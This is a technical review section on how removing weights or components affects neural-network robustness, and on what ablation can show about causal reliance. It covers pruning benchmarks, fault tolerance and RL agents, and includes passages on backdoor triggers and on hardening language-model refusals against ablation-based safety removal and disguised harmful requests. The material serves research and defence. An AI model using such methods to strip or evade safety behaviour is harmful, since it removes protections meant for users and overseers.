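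Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that the effect of weight removal on robustness to altered inputs depends on what the experimenter removes, when, and by which criterion, and on how the network was trained. Whether the network is retrained after losing weights and how its inputs are altered matter at least as much. In this section, "robustness" means robustness to altered inputs, and "tolerance" means tolerance to weight loss.

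### Most studies remove small weights and then retrain

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and classified 26 methods for making a network small and resistant to attack. Thirteen remove the parameters with the lowest magnitudes or use a variant of that rule, and another eleven remove those with the lowest importance scores. Almost all of the methods train the network further after selecting which parameters to remove, usually on data that includes attacked images.

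Engineers have no reason to delete the largest weights first, so most of the evidence concerns how robust a network can become with few weights. Little of it shows what a trained network loses when its large weights are removed. A direct test would zero the largest weights of a trained network, compare the result with a control of equal squared norm, and run a new attack against each damaged copy. None of the experiments described below does this.

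The most closely related work is the sycophancy experiment by Shapira and colleagues, which selects weights using a score that tends to favour large ones. It suggests that removing a few well-chosen weights can improve robustness, at least against one kind of altered prompt.

Piras and colleagues point out that results also conflict because each method was tested with its own experimental setup and attacks, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. They therefore built a common benchmark and retested the methods on it with more reliable attacks, such as AutoAttack.

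### The claim that sparsity improves robustness

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) drew the general conclusion in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* that sparse weights improve robustness. Part of their argument is a theorem that uses the product of the norms of a network's weight matrices to limit how fast its margin can change. Smaller norms reduce this limit but, as with other bounds of this kind, that doesn't guarantee a more robust network.

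The other part is experimental. They gave several image classifiers adversarial training, removed 30%, 60% or 90% of the weights in one step, and then repeated the adversarial training on what was left. To test the result, they ran a 100-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. These are the robust accuracies when they removed the smallest weights across the whole network:

| Network and dataset | Intact | 30% removed | 60% removed | 90% removed |
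| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4% | 46.6% | 49.6% | 47.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 44.7% | 44.2% | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| DenseNet-BC, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 42.9% | 36.9% |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 14.4% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet121, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.7% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

On CIFAR-10, most pruned networks were slightly less robust than the intact ones, and only 2 of 18 improved, counting both layerwise and global removal. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and where the intact networks did poorly, 10 of 12 improved. Overall, these results suggest that networks can lose many small weights without becoming much less robust.

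Even that gain is hard to attribute to removing weights, because the pruned networks were trained to convergence a second time and the intact networks apparently were not. Retraining an intact network for the same number of passes would separate the effect of removing weights from that of extra training. It's also possible that the networks overfitted Tiny-ImageNet, which has fewer images per class, and that having fewer weights reduced the overfitting.

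Another experiment in the same paper makes sparsity look even less important. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse VGG16, copied its weights back into the full-size network, filled the empty positions with their original starting values, and continued training. The resulting full-size networks were the most robust, with a robust accuracy of 47.0% to 47.6%, compared with 44.7% for ordinary adversarial training and about 45% for the sparse networks with 80% and 90% of their weights removed.

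Wang and colleagues explain this by extending "sparsity" to include weights that are close to zero but still present, which were more common in these networks. That may usefully describe what training produced, but it differs from the claim that removing connections makes a network robust.

### Removing up to 99% of the weights

More recent methods don't rely on magnitude alone to choose which weights to remove. HYDRA and HARP, two of the methods in the survey, start with an adversarially trained network and freeze its weights. They then give each weight a score, adjust the scores to reduce the error on attacked images, and keep only the weights with the highest scores. Finally, they fine-tune the pruned network.

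Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tested both methods with AutoAttack, and they also measured robust accuracy before fine-tuning. Here are the results for HYDRA on CIFAR-10:

| Weights removed | ResNet18, before fine-tuning | ResNet18, after | VGG16, before fine-tuning | VGG16, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 48.6% | 47.6% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 46.8% | 38.1% | 43.1% |
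| 95% | 45.6% | 43.0% | 31.8% | 40.8% |
| 99% | 35.2% | 36.1% | 20.5% | 33.2% |

ResNet18 hardly needed the fine-tuning, which slightly reduced its robustness in three of the four rows. In VGG16, fine-tuning raised robustness by 4 to 13 points. Two studies of the same removal method could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how much robustness depends on the removed weights if they used different networks, or if one measured robustness before fine-tuning and the other after.

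The figures before fine-tuning come close to measuring a pure ablation because the surviving weights keep their trained values, though this also depends on whether the stored normalisation statistics stayed fixed. But we can't infer from them that the removed 80% or 90% played no part in the original network's robustness, because searching for a good mask is itself a kind of training. In another method that Piras and colleagues tested, the search starts with random weights and never changes them, so any ability the resulting network has comes from the choice of which weights to delete.

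After fine-tuning, accuracy on ordinary images barely depended on how many weights HYDRA removed. ResNet18 scored 80.7% with 80% of its weights removed and 80.5% with 99% removed. Robust accuracy fell by more than 11 points over the same range, so the ratio of robust to ordinary accuracy, which approximates conditional robust accuracy, fell from 59% to 45%. A compressed network can thus keep its accuracy on ordinary images after losing much of its resistance to attack, which agrees with what *Adversarial robustness of pruned neural networks* reported earlier for heavy pruning.

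Some of the loss in robust accuracy depends on how the removed weights are distributed across layers. HARP also learns how many weights to remove from each layer. With 99% of the weights removed, a ResNet18 pruned with HARP had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, 6 points higher than one pruned with HYDRA.

S2AP, the paper's new method, makes the search for a mask more stable. At each step, it shifts the scores in the direction that does the most harm, then adjusts them to work well after the shift, so that tiny score changes no longer alter which weights are kept. On CIFAR-10, this improved robust accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. These gains are smaller than the loss from increasing removal from 80% to 99%. They concern which mask to choose and don't show whether removing weights is a good idea.

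### Losing random weights while under attack

Dangarikar and Merkel combined two kinds of removal in one experiment. They first removed between 0% and 80% of the smallest weights in a small digit classifier and retrained it, with adversarial training, to repair the damage. Then they zeroed random surviving weights without any retraining, to imitate faults in a chip. Their results for the stronger attack, averaged over five training runs, include:

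| Smallest weights pruned first | Clean, no faults | Attacked, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | Attacked, 40% faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.4% | 91.2% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 91.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

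Without faults, pruning barely changed either kind of accuracy. This again shows that retraining can repair the effects of pruning. Recognizing digits is also an easy task that a network can do without many of its small weights, so the result may not hold for harder images.

The faults are more informative about robustness, and the third row is the easiest to interpret because its five runs gave similar results. Random weight loss lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points and robust accuracy by 10.2. If the attack had succeeded against the same share of correctly classified images as before, robust accuracy would have fallen only to 86.9%, but it fell to 81.1%. So losing random weights seems to have made these networks not only less accurate but also easier to attack. The standard error on robust accuracy is about 2 points, so this is reasonable evidence, though only for one small network on MNIST.

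Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training images and that faults push it back towards them, so that smaller changes to an image are enough to change the network's answer. Measuring the margin and the gradient before and after the faults would test this, since the boundary could also come closer because the network had become more sensitive.

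They also concluded that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults, although one might expect a smaller network to have less spare capacity. The unpruned networks varied so much between runs that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Moderately pruned networks look the most fault-tolerant in the table, but this could be due to chance.

The fault percentages are shares of the weights left after pruning, not of the original weights, so a network that loses 80% of its weights to pruning and then 40% of the rest to faults keeps 12% of its original weights. Networks reduced this far still classified 72% of ordinary digits correctly, about the same as unpruned networks that kept 60% of their weights. The exact share of faults is a little uncertain because the procedure zeroes "10% of the remaining active weights" at each step, which would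 remove less than the stated 80% after eight steps.

### Agents that act on altered observations

Pedley and colleagues studied agents that learn to control three simulated bodies, called Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. An attacker slightly alters what the agent observes at every step, while the body and the ground stay as they are. They used four attacks:

- random changes within the allowed budget
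- changes that lower the reward predicted by the critic, a second network that judges the agent's situation
- changes that shift the agent's choice of action as far as possible
- changes that lead to actions with a low value according to a separately trained estimate

The paper lists five pruning strategies, including no pruning. The other four remove weights at random, remove the smallest weights, remove the smallest weights while still passing updates through the mask, or remove the weights with the lowest first-order estimate of their effect. Removal starts a quarter of the way through training and proceeds gradually, so the agents can adapt as they lose weights.

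For each strategy and body, Pedley and colleagues picked the "sweet spot", the removal fraction with the best average of normal and attacked reward. The table gives the attacked reward there, averaged over the attacks, with 1 standing for an unpruned agent that also had robust training:

| Rule | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest-first | 1.26 (30% removed) | 1.24 (70%) | 1.23 (90%) |
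| Smallest-first, with updates through the mask | 1.22 (90%) | 0.90 (70%) | 1.28 (50%) |
| Lowest first-order estimate | 1.28 (85%) | 1.13 (30%) | 1.26 (85%) |
| Random | 1.33 (90%) | 1.37 (30%) | 1.35 (85%) |

Random removal did better on all three bodies. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of random removal as the least reliable method and smallest-first as the most stable. Comparing the worst of the five training runs doesn't resolve the conflict, because random removal still did better than smallest-first on Hopper (1.06 against 0.92) and Walker2d (1.11 against 0.53), though worse on HalfCheetah (0.91 against 1.00).

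The text also says that smallest-first removal consistently works best with 30% to 70% of weights removed, but in the table it peaks at 90% on HalfCheetah. If there is a real benefit, the results are not good evidence that it comes from removing small weights in particular.

Choosing the sweet spot after seeing the results also inflates the scores. Suppose pruning had no effect, and an experimenter tried ten removal fractions, measuring normal and attacked reward with independent errors of standard deviation 0.15. The fraction with the highest average of the two rewards would show an attacked reward of about 1.16 by chance, instead of 1. Most gains in the table are larger than that, and the real errors may be smaller, but choosing the fraction on one set of training runs and measuring the reward on another would remove this bias.

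The benefits of pruning also depended on the attack. On Hopper, pruning helped most against the attacks that shift the agent's actions or use the separately trained estimate. It helped less, and less consistently, against the attack that uses the critic. Pedley and colleagues take this to mean that pruning helps more against broad disturbances than targeted ones.

Pedley and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much an attacker can reduce an agent's reward by altering its observations. Setting weights to zero never raises this limit, but it can make the agent worse at its task. An agent with all its weights at zero ignores its observations, so altering them can't lower its reward, but it can't walk either. A second limit accounts for this by adding the reward lost through pruning. They also note that further training can enlarge the remaining weights and raise the limit again. The proof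 therefore covers a single removal from a finished agent, while the experiments combine removal with training.

### Shifted data, and the difference between gradient and magnitude

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, found a case in which removing parts of a network that seemed important, judging by their gradients, improved its performance on unfamiliar inputs. A weight's gradient is how fast the error changes when the weight changes slightly. It differs from the weight's magnitude, so a weight of 2 can have a gradient of zero. Ye cites Han and colleagues for the use of gradients in pruning, but they removed weights by magnitude.

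The experiments used small transformers trained either to reverse or to sort lists of three to seven numbers. Ye then tested them on longer lists, a simple form of distribution shift. Each network has 16 attention heads and 4 MLPs. For each of these 20 components, Ye measured the size of the gradient and, separately, how much accuracy fell when the component's average output replaced its actual output. This replacement ablates whole components through their activations, not individual weights.

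The two measures agreed fairly well for reversing lists, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 over ten training runs, but only weakly for sorting, with 0.32. Ye then removed two components whose gradients ranked much higher than their measured effect, or two for which the opposite was true, and reported the accuracy on longer lists for one run of each task:

| Task | Intact | Two high-gradient components removed | Two low-gradient components removed |
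| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | 65.0% | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| Reversing | 35.5% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

Accuracy rose by 3.5 points in one network and fell by 27 points in the other. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percent, which would fit a test set of 200 lists. If so, the gain is seven more lists sorted correctly. Ye chose the components partly because removing them one at a time did little harm on the longer lists, so a small gain from removing two of them is not very surprising.

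Removing high-gradient components changed sorting accuracy on lists of lengths seen in training by at most 9 points in eight of nine runs, sometimes improving it. In the ninth, accuracy fell from 91% to 52%. Ye describes the harmless cases as noise left over from training and the harmful one as a circuit that overfits. But showing that a component overfits would require evidence that removing it lowers accuracy on lists of those lengths and raises accuracy, or at least doesn't lower it, on longer ones.

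The run with the 3.5-point gain comes closer to that pattern, since its accuracy on familiar lists fell from 92% to 86%. We would expect both changes from removing a feature that predicts well in training but misleads elsewhere, though both are small.

Ye attributes the mismatch to gradients reflecting training error rather than the ability to generalise. However, the gradients in the experiment came from the longer lists themselves, so the mismatch must have another source. It may be that a gradient describes tiny changes to a component's weights, while an ablation removes the component's contribution altogether. The result is a good reason not to predict the effect of a removal from gradients, but it provides no evidence about large weights.

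### Corruptions, spurious features and backdoors

Pruning seems to affect robustness to common corruptions less than robustness to attacks. This comparison rests on *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, which found that the amount of pruning made little difference to corruption robustness. Piras and colleagues also tested their method against common corruptions and consider the results favourable. Their results help show how to choose which weights to remove, but not whether removing them improves robustness.

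A corruption usually damages many features at once, so there may be no small group of weights whose removal would help. A spurious feature, such as the grass behind a cow, is a better target if it no longer predicts the label in the test images.

Backdoors allow a more controlled version of the same test. An attacker interferes with training so that a rare pattern, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, makes the model behave in a way the attacker chose. The experimenter knows exactly what the pattern is and, after each ablation, can measure both the model's accuracy on images without it and how often the pattern still triggers the planted behaviour.

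Suppose an ablation lowers the trigger's success rate from 95% to 10% and ordinary accuracy only from 90% to 88%. This ablation has removed the backdoor and left the classifier mostly intact. If accuracy had instead fallen to 12%, the ablation would have destroyed the classifier rather than removed the backdoor. Even in the first case, the result must be compared with ablating a matched random set of weights, because the backdoor might be fragile enough to disappear after almost any damage.

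### Spreading safety behaviour through a language model

In several open-weight language models, refusing harmful requests depends heavily on a small share of the parameters. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to make refusal depend on more of the model. They fine-tuned four models while progressively switching off the parts that mattered most for refusal, so that other parts had to take over, and restored the switched-off parts at the end.

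They then tried to remove the safety behaviour again. The score in the table runs from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer to a harmful request, so lower is safer. The last column covers ten ways of rewording or disguising harmful requests, with the model intact:

| Model | Removal method that guided the hardening | A different removal method | Disguised requests answered |
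| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 53% → 33% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 42% → 13% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 69% → 27% |

The first two columns measure tolerance and the third measures robustness. Both improved in every model, even though the fine-tuning data did not include disguised requests designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The data did include 1,000 examples of preferred and rejected responses from a safety dataset, which may explain some of the improvement in robustness.

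Hardening the models had only small side effects. Out of 100 harmless requests, Gemma wrongly refused 4, up from 2, and the other models refused the same number as before or fewer. But the fine-tuning data included 150 prompts from the same benchmark, so the models had been trained on very similar questions. On two tests of everyday reasoning, Gemma lost about 2 points and Llama 3 8B gained between 2 and 3.

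A lower score after removal may mean that the behaviour has spread, or that it now depends on a different small set of neurons that the removal method fails to find. An attack on an image classifier can similarly fail because its gradients are useless.

Llama 3 8B with an earlier defence called Circuit Breaker scored only 0.16 under the first removal method but 0.79 under the second, which shows that a model can resist one method and still be vulnerable to the other. The hardened Llama 3 8B withstood both. The scores of 0.37 and 0.44 for Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 suggest that their refusals still depend substantially on neurons that the second method can locate.

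Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also report that the defended models still gave few harmful answers after losing three times as many neurons as were removed from the undefended models. This is better evidence that the behaviour has spread, because if the models had only come to depend on neurons slightly lower in the ranking, the larger removal would probably have included them. The restored parts may also help, since a model with both the old and the new route to a refusal can still refuse after losing one.

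## What an ablation result can and cannot establish about causal reliance

Suppose an experimenter zeroes 1,000 large weights in an image classifier, runs a fresh attack, and finds that accuracy under attack has dropped from 50% to 30%. If nothing else changed, removing those weights caused the 20-point drop for this network, on these images and under this attack. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that such control is unusual, because in most causal research, researchers don't know the full causal model, can't read every variable and can't intervene as often as they like.

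The result also meets the basic definition of causal reliance, since the behaviour changed when only those weights changed. But people who say that a network "relies on these weights for its robustness" usually mean more. They may mean that no other weights could do the job, or that these weights specifically help the network resist attacks rather than recognise images in general. They also assume that the damage came from losing what the weights did, not from the zeros that replaced them. Any of these claims can be false even if the 20-point drop is real.

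Robustness here means input robustness. Most of the experiments on compensation used ordinary inputs, so they concern tolerance to losing parts of a network.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Most ablations test only whether a set of weights is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that removing the set destroys the behaviour. Testing whether the set is sufficient requires removing everything else and checking that the behaviour survives.

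Take two units that each output 1 for a picture of a cat and 0 otherwise. The network answers "cat" if their sum exceeds a threshold. This is its answer to a picture of a cat:

| Units left | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Cat | Cat |
| First only | Cat | Not a cat |
| Second only | Cat | Not a cat |
| Neither | Not a cat | Not a cat |

With a threshold of 0.5, each unit is sufficient but not necessary. Removing either one alone leaves the behaviour intact, but removing both destroys it. Testing the units one at a time would therefore give both a score of zero, the same as units that do nothing. With a threshold of 1.5, each unit is necessary but not sufficient.

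Philosophers call it overdetermination when several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this is very common in neural networks, where many neurons act at once and some have similar effects. A related problem is preemption, in which one component produces an effect while another that could produce it stays inactive. Simple ablation can then find the first component, but it will miss the second unless the experimenter removes the first beforehand. Rankings made by removing one weight at a time, like Chen and colleagues' ranking for image classifiers, can miss redundant weights for the same reason.

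The complementary test keeps only the chosen set of parameters and ablates the rest. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) describes a common version called circuit discovery, which searches for a small part of a model that can do a task when everything else is ablated. To test robustness this way, the experimenter has to measure accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack. A subnetwork that scores 88% on ordinary images and 20% under attack is sufficient for recognising ordinary images but not for resisting attacks.

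Passing this test doesn't show that the intact network depends on the chosen set. With a threshold of 0.5, the first and second units each pass alone. Searching for the set can also be a kind of training, as it was with HYDRA's masks. Failing is ambiguous too, because removing nearly everything else may disrupt the set even if the intact network relies on it. Random sets of the same size, spread over the same layers, give a baseline for both outcomes.

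Patching, which copies an activation from a run on another input, is a different test of sufficiency. In one small transformer, Khemais patched the output of a single MLP and changed the answer in 85% of cases. After he ablated the weights that produce that output, the network still answered 57% of prompts of the same kind correctly. The patch was usually enough to change the answer, even though the network could often answer correctly without the component.

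### When the rest of the network compensates

McGrath and colleagues studied compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the most likely next word, with the other layers held at their normal outputs. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

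"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This was unexpected, because removing a layer could also disrupt the layers after it. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

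If later layers make up for 70% of an ablated layer's effect, a layer that directly adds 10 points to a word's score might seem to add only 3 when someone ablates it. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a small ablation effect that a component is unimportant. They ablated whole layers, however, so the 70% figure may not apply to individual weights.

"Self-repair" suggests that the network responds to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation was there all along. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then weakened and reversed the core's signal in steps and measured the contribution of other components further along:

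E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core's signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, because it opposes the core even in the intact model. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

Suppose the core adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a second component adds 8 minus 0.7 times whatever the core adds. The numbers are then:

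| Removed | Core adds | Second component adds | Score | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| Core | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Second component | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The second component follows the same linear rule before and after the core is removed, but after the removal it looks like a backup that has just become active. Removing both also does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, so a large joint effect doesn't prove that a network has dormant backups.

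A better test is to weaken the core gradually and plot the component's response. The plot should be a straight line for a counterweight, but should bend for a component that switches on only after serious damage. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to results at three strengths and used them to predict the results at two strengths in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, which is good evidence for a steady response within the normal range of the signal. But they studied a single true-or-false task and chose components whose output words relate to truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

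How to interpret a small ablation effect depends on which explanation is right. With a counterweight, the damage of 3 correctly measures how much the intact network's answer depends on the core, and the direct effect of 10 overstates it. With a true backup, the damage of 3 understates the core's normal contribution.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a way to find the compensating components, though it doesn't settle what they are. They gave GPT-2 small the kind of sentence that Faumi used, where the next word should be the name of the person receiving a drink. Three attention heads help produce that name. Removing all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads, and removing these along with the original three did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual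 effects.

The method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model and 50% for guessing.

To check whether any equally severe damage would reveal the same backups, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the true set. They matched the sets on depth in the model, the damage caused by removing them and how far removing them shifted the model's output. Removing these sets instead lowered the method's score to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on how severe the damage was.

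The same procedure could work for weights. An experimenter would remove the large weights, then ablate other groups one at a time and look for those whose ablation has a larger effect than it did in the intact network. This takes just two evaluations per group, but it can find substitutes only for the weights removed first.

### Averaging over many removals

The interaction between two parts is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone:

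I = D₁₂ − D₁ − D₂

In the two-unit network, let D be 1 if the network stops recognising the cat and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so either unit can replace the other. With a threshold of 1.5, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so both are necessary. Larger sets also have interactions among three or more parts. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect after an earlier removal is the sum of all interactions between that component and the removed set, so the experimenter doesn't have to calculate each one.

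Another approach, the Shapley value from game theory, gives each part a single score. The experimenter removes the parts one by one, credits each with the extra damage its removal causes, and averages these credits over all possible orders of removal. With a threshold of 0.5, all the damage comes from the second removal, whichever unit that is, so each unit scores ½. The Shapley value therefore gives credit to redundant units that would score zero if each were ablated alone.

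With a threshold of 1.5, removing either unit causes all the damage, and each unit again scores ½. So the Shapley value can't distinguish units that can replace each other from units that are both required, and it doesn't predict the effect of removing just one. For that, we also need the interaction or the separate ablation results.

An exact calculation tests every subset of the parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. At one second per test, 20 groups of weights take 12 days and 30 groups take 34 years. Running a fresh attack on every damaged network would take much longer. Sampling is faster, since 100 random orders of 20 groups need about 2,000 tests. But even one order of the roughly 11 million individual weights in ResNet-18 would need 11 million tests, so the experimenter has to group the weights first.

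The averages can also be misleading in fragile networks. On average, half of the other parts are already missing when a given part is removed. If the classifier's accuracy has fallen to chance by then, further removals can't visibly lower it, and the scores mostly reflect the early removals in each order.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a large, reliable ablation effect doesn't show what the removed part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested inferring a part's function from the effect of removing it. They used the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. In a simulation of the chip, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which of three games it could still start: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

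Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the games happen to depend on them in different ways. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stops only Donkey Kong.

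The chip has no random noise, and the simulation removed exactly one transistor at a time, so the mistake doesn't come from poor data. Finding one transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong and another whose removal stops only Space Invaders wouldn't help either. Researchers often treat this pattern as evidence of two separate mechanisms, but neither transistor would be specialised for a game.

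Recognising ordinary images and recognising attacked images are like two of these games. Some weights are needed for both, like the 1,560 transistors that every game required. Removing the super weight from a language model would presumably ruin its responses to misleading prompts, but only because it would ruin all its responses. Other weights might matter only under attack and still do something ordinary, such as setting the overall strength of a layer's signal.

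Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor performed a single operation over and over. For a neural network, this means changing one thing about the inputs at a time. It also helps to test predictions about new cases. If a set of weights helps a network resist small changes to pixels, removing it should also reduce robustness under attacks and on datasets that the experimenter didn't use to find it. The sycophancy weights that Shapira and colleagues found passed such a test but also affected how the models responded to reliable evidence, so a result can carry over to new data even when the weights' label is too narrow.

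### Measuring an effect that is specific to robustness

To tell a robustness mechanism from weights that a network needs for everything, let C and R be clean and robust accuracy before the ablation, and C′ and R′ the same measures afterwards. The extra loss under attack is

(R − R′) − (C − C′)

The specific effect is this extra loss for the chosen weights minus its average for matched random controls. For example:

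| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra loss under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 90% | 50% | – |
| Chosen weights removed | 88% | 30% | 20 − 2 = 18 points |
| Matched random weights removed | 87% | 46% | 4 − 3 = 1 point |

The specific effect is 17 points. It may still be misleading if either kind of accuracy is close to its limit.

Extra loss, the drop in robust accuracy minus the drop in clean accuracy, can mislead when robust accuracy has little room to fall. Suppose an ablation ruins the classifier, so that clean accuracy falls from 90% to 10% and robust accuracy from 50% to 10%. The extra loss is 40 − 80 = −40 points, as if the removal had protected the network from attacks. The same problem arises when a network already gets every attacked image wrong, because its robust accuracy can't fall further.

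Clean accuracy can also be too close to its ceiling to show damage. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points on every image and an attack reduces this margin by 3, so the network classifies every image correctly with or without the attack. An ablation then lowers every margin by 2.5. Clean images still have a margin of 2.5, so clean accuracy stays at 100%. Attacked images have a margin of −0.5, so robust accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The attack is no stronger than before, and the ablation did the same damage to every image, but only the attacked images were close enough to the decision boundary to become misclassified.

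Ablating control weights matched by layer, number and magnitude may still do less general damage than ablating the chosen set, so it helps to match the damage as well, as Gong and colleagues did with their 16 sets of heads. An experimenter could draw many random sets of weights, keep those whose ablation lowers the clean margin by about as much as ablating the chosen set does, and compare robust accuracy across the sets. The experimenter could also use unaltered images that are hard enough that the intact network gets about as many right as it does under attack.

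A finding of no specific effect needs equally careful checking, as did the null result that Borobia and colleagues reported for surviving features.

### Damage from the replacement value

Ablation can also put a network into states that may never have occurred in training. For example, a weight of 2 whose input always lies between 9 and 11 contributes between 18 and 22 to its neuron's total. Setting the weight to zero lowers that total by about 20 on every input, even though the contribution only varied by 2 in either direction. Adding a constant 20 to the neuron as well would still remove the information the connection carried about its input, but would change the total by at most 2.

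Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion". They call the other kind of damage "spoofing", in which the replacement value makes the network treat the input as a different one, or as a combination that it has never seen. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction for input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. A constant carries no information about the input, so every constant deletes the same information. Any damage beyond what a* causes must therefore come from spoofing.

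They tested this on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the same name task as Gong and colleagues. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its mean output, and 18% as much as using its output on another prompt. By this measure, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement.

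However, replacing a component with the optimal constant measures something slightly different, namely how well the model could perform without that component. Because the experimenter fits the constant to the task, the fitting can compensate for some of the damage, as retraining after ablation can. Reporting results for both zero and the optimal constant shows how much the choice of replacement matters.

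Zero isn't always a harsh choice. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed half of the attention neurons in several models at random and compared different replacements. These are the accuracies of Mistral 7B at predicting the next token and of ViT, an image classifier:

| Replacement for the removed neurons | Mistral 7B | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- |
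| None removed | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Each neuron's most common value | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Mean value | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Values from random characters or pixels | 27.0% | 39.3% |

Ablating the same neurons lowered Mistral's performance by either 9 or 33 points, depending on what replaced their values. In ViT, the first three replacements worked about equally well. Most of these neurons have values centred on zero, so zero is close to a normal value for them. Li and Janson's experiment ablated whole heads and MLPs, which may explain why replacing values with zero did much more harm there.

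Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero can have opposite effects on different inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when a statement is true and 2 when a matching statement is false. A neutral value would be 4, and 0 is 4 below it. For the true statement, whose activation is normally 2 above neutral, zeroing reverses the signal and doubles its strength. For the false statement, whose activation is normally 2 below neutral, zeroing doubles the signal's strength without reversing it. An average over both statements mixes these two effects, and neither is simply the loss of the neuron's information.

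### Two ablations with opposite results

Khemais found a case in which ablating an additional component reversed the conclusion. He trained small transformers on prompts that list keys and their values, followed by either a key or a code for a key. A marker indicates which it is, and the network must output the corresponding value.

In one network, Khemais removed part of a single attention head's weights. The network then decoded plain prompts as if they were coded, giving the wrongly decoded answer on 93% of them, while still answering 96% of the coded prompts correctly. When he also removed part of the MLP in the same layer, the network stopped decoding. It took the code literally on 98% of the coded prompts and answered almost all of the plain ones correctly.

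Each ablation looks complete, because the network fails almost every time on one kind of prompt and does nearly as well as before on the other. We might conclude from the first result that the network needs the head to read plain keys, and from the second that it needs the same head, with the MLP, to read codes.

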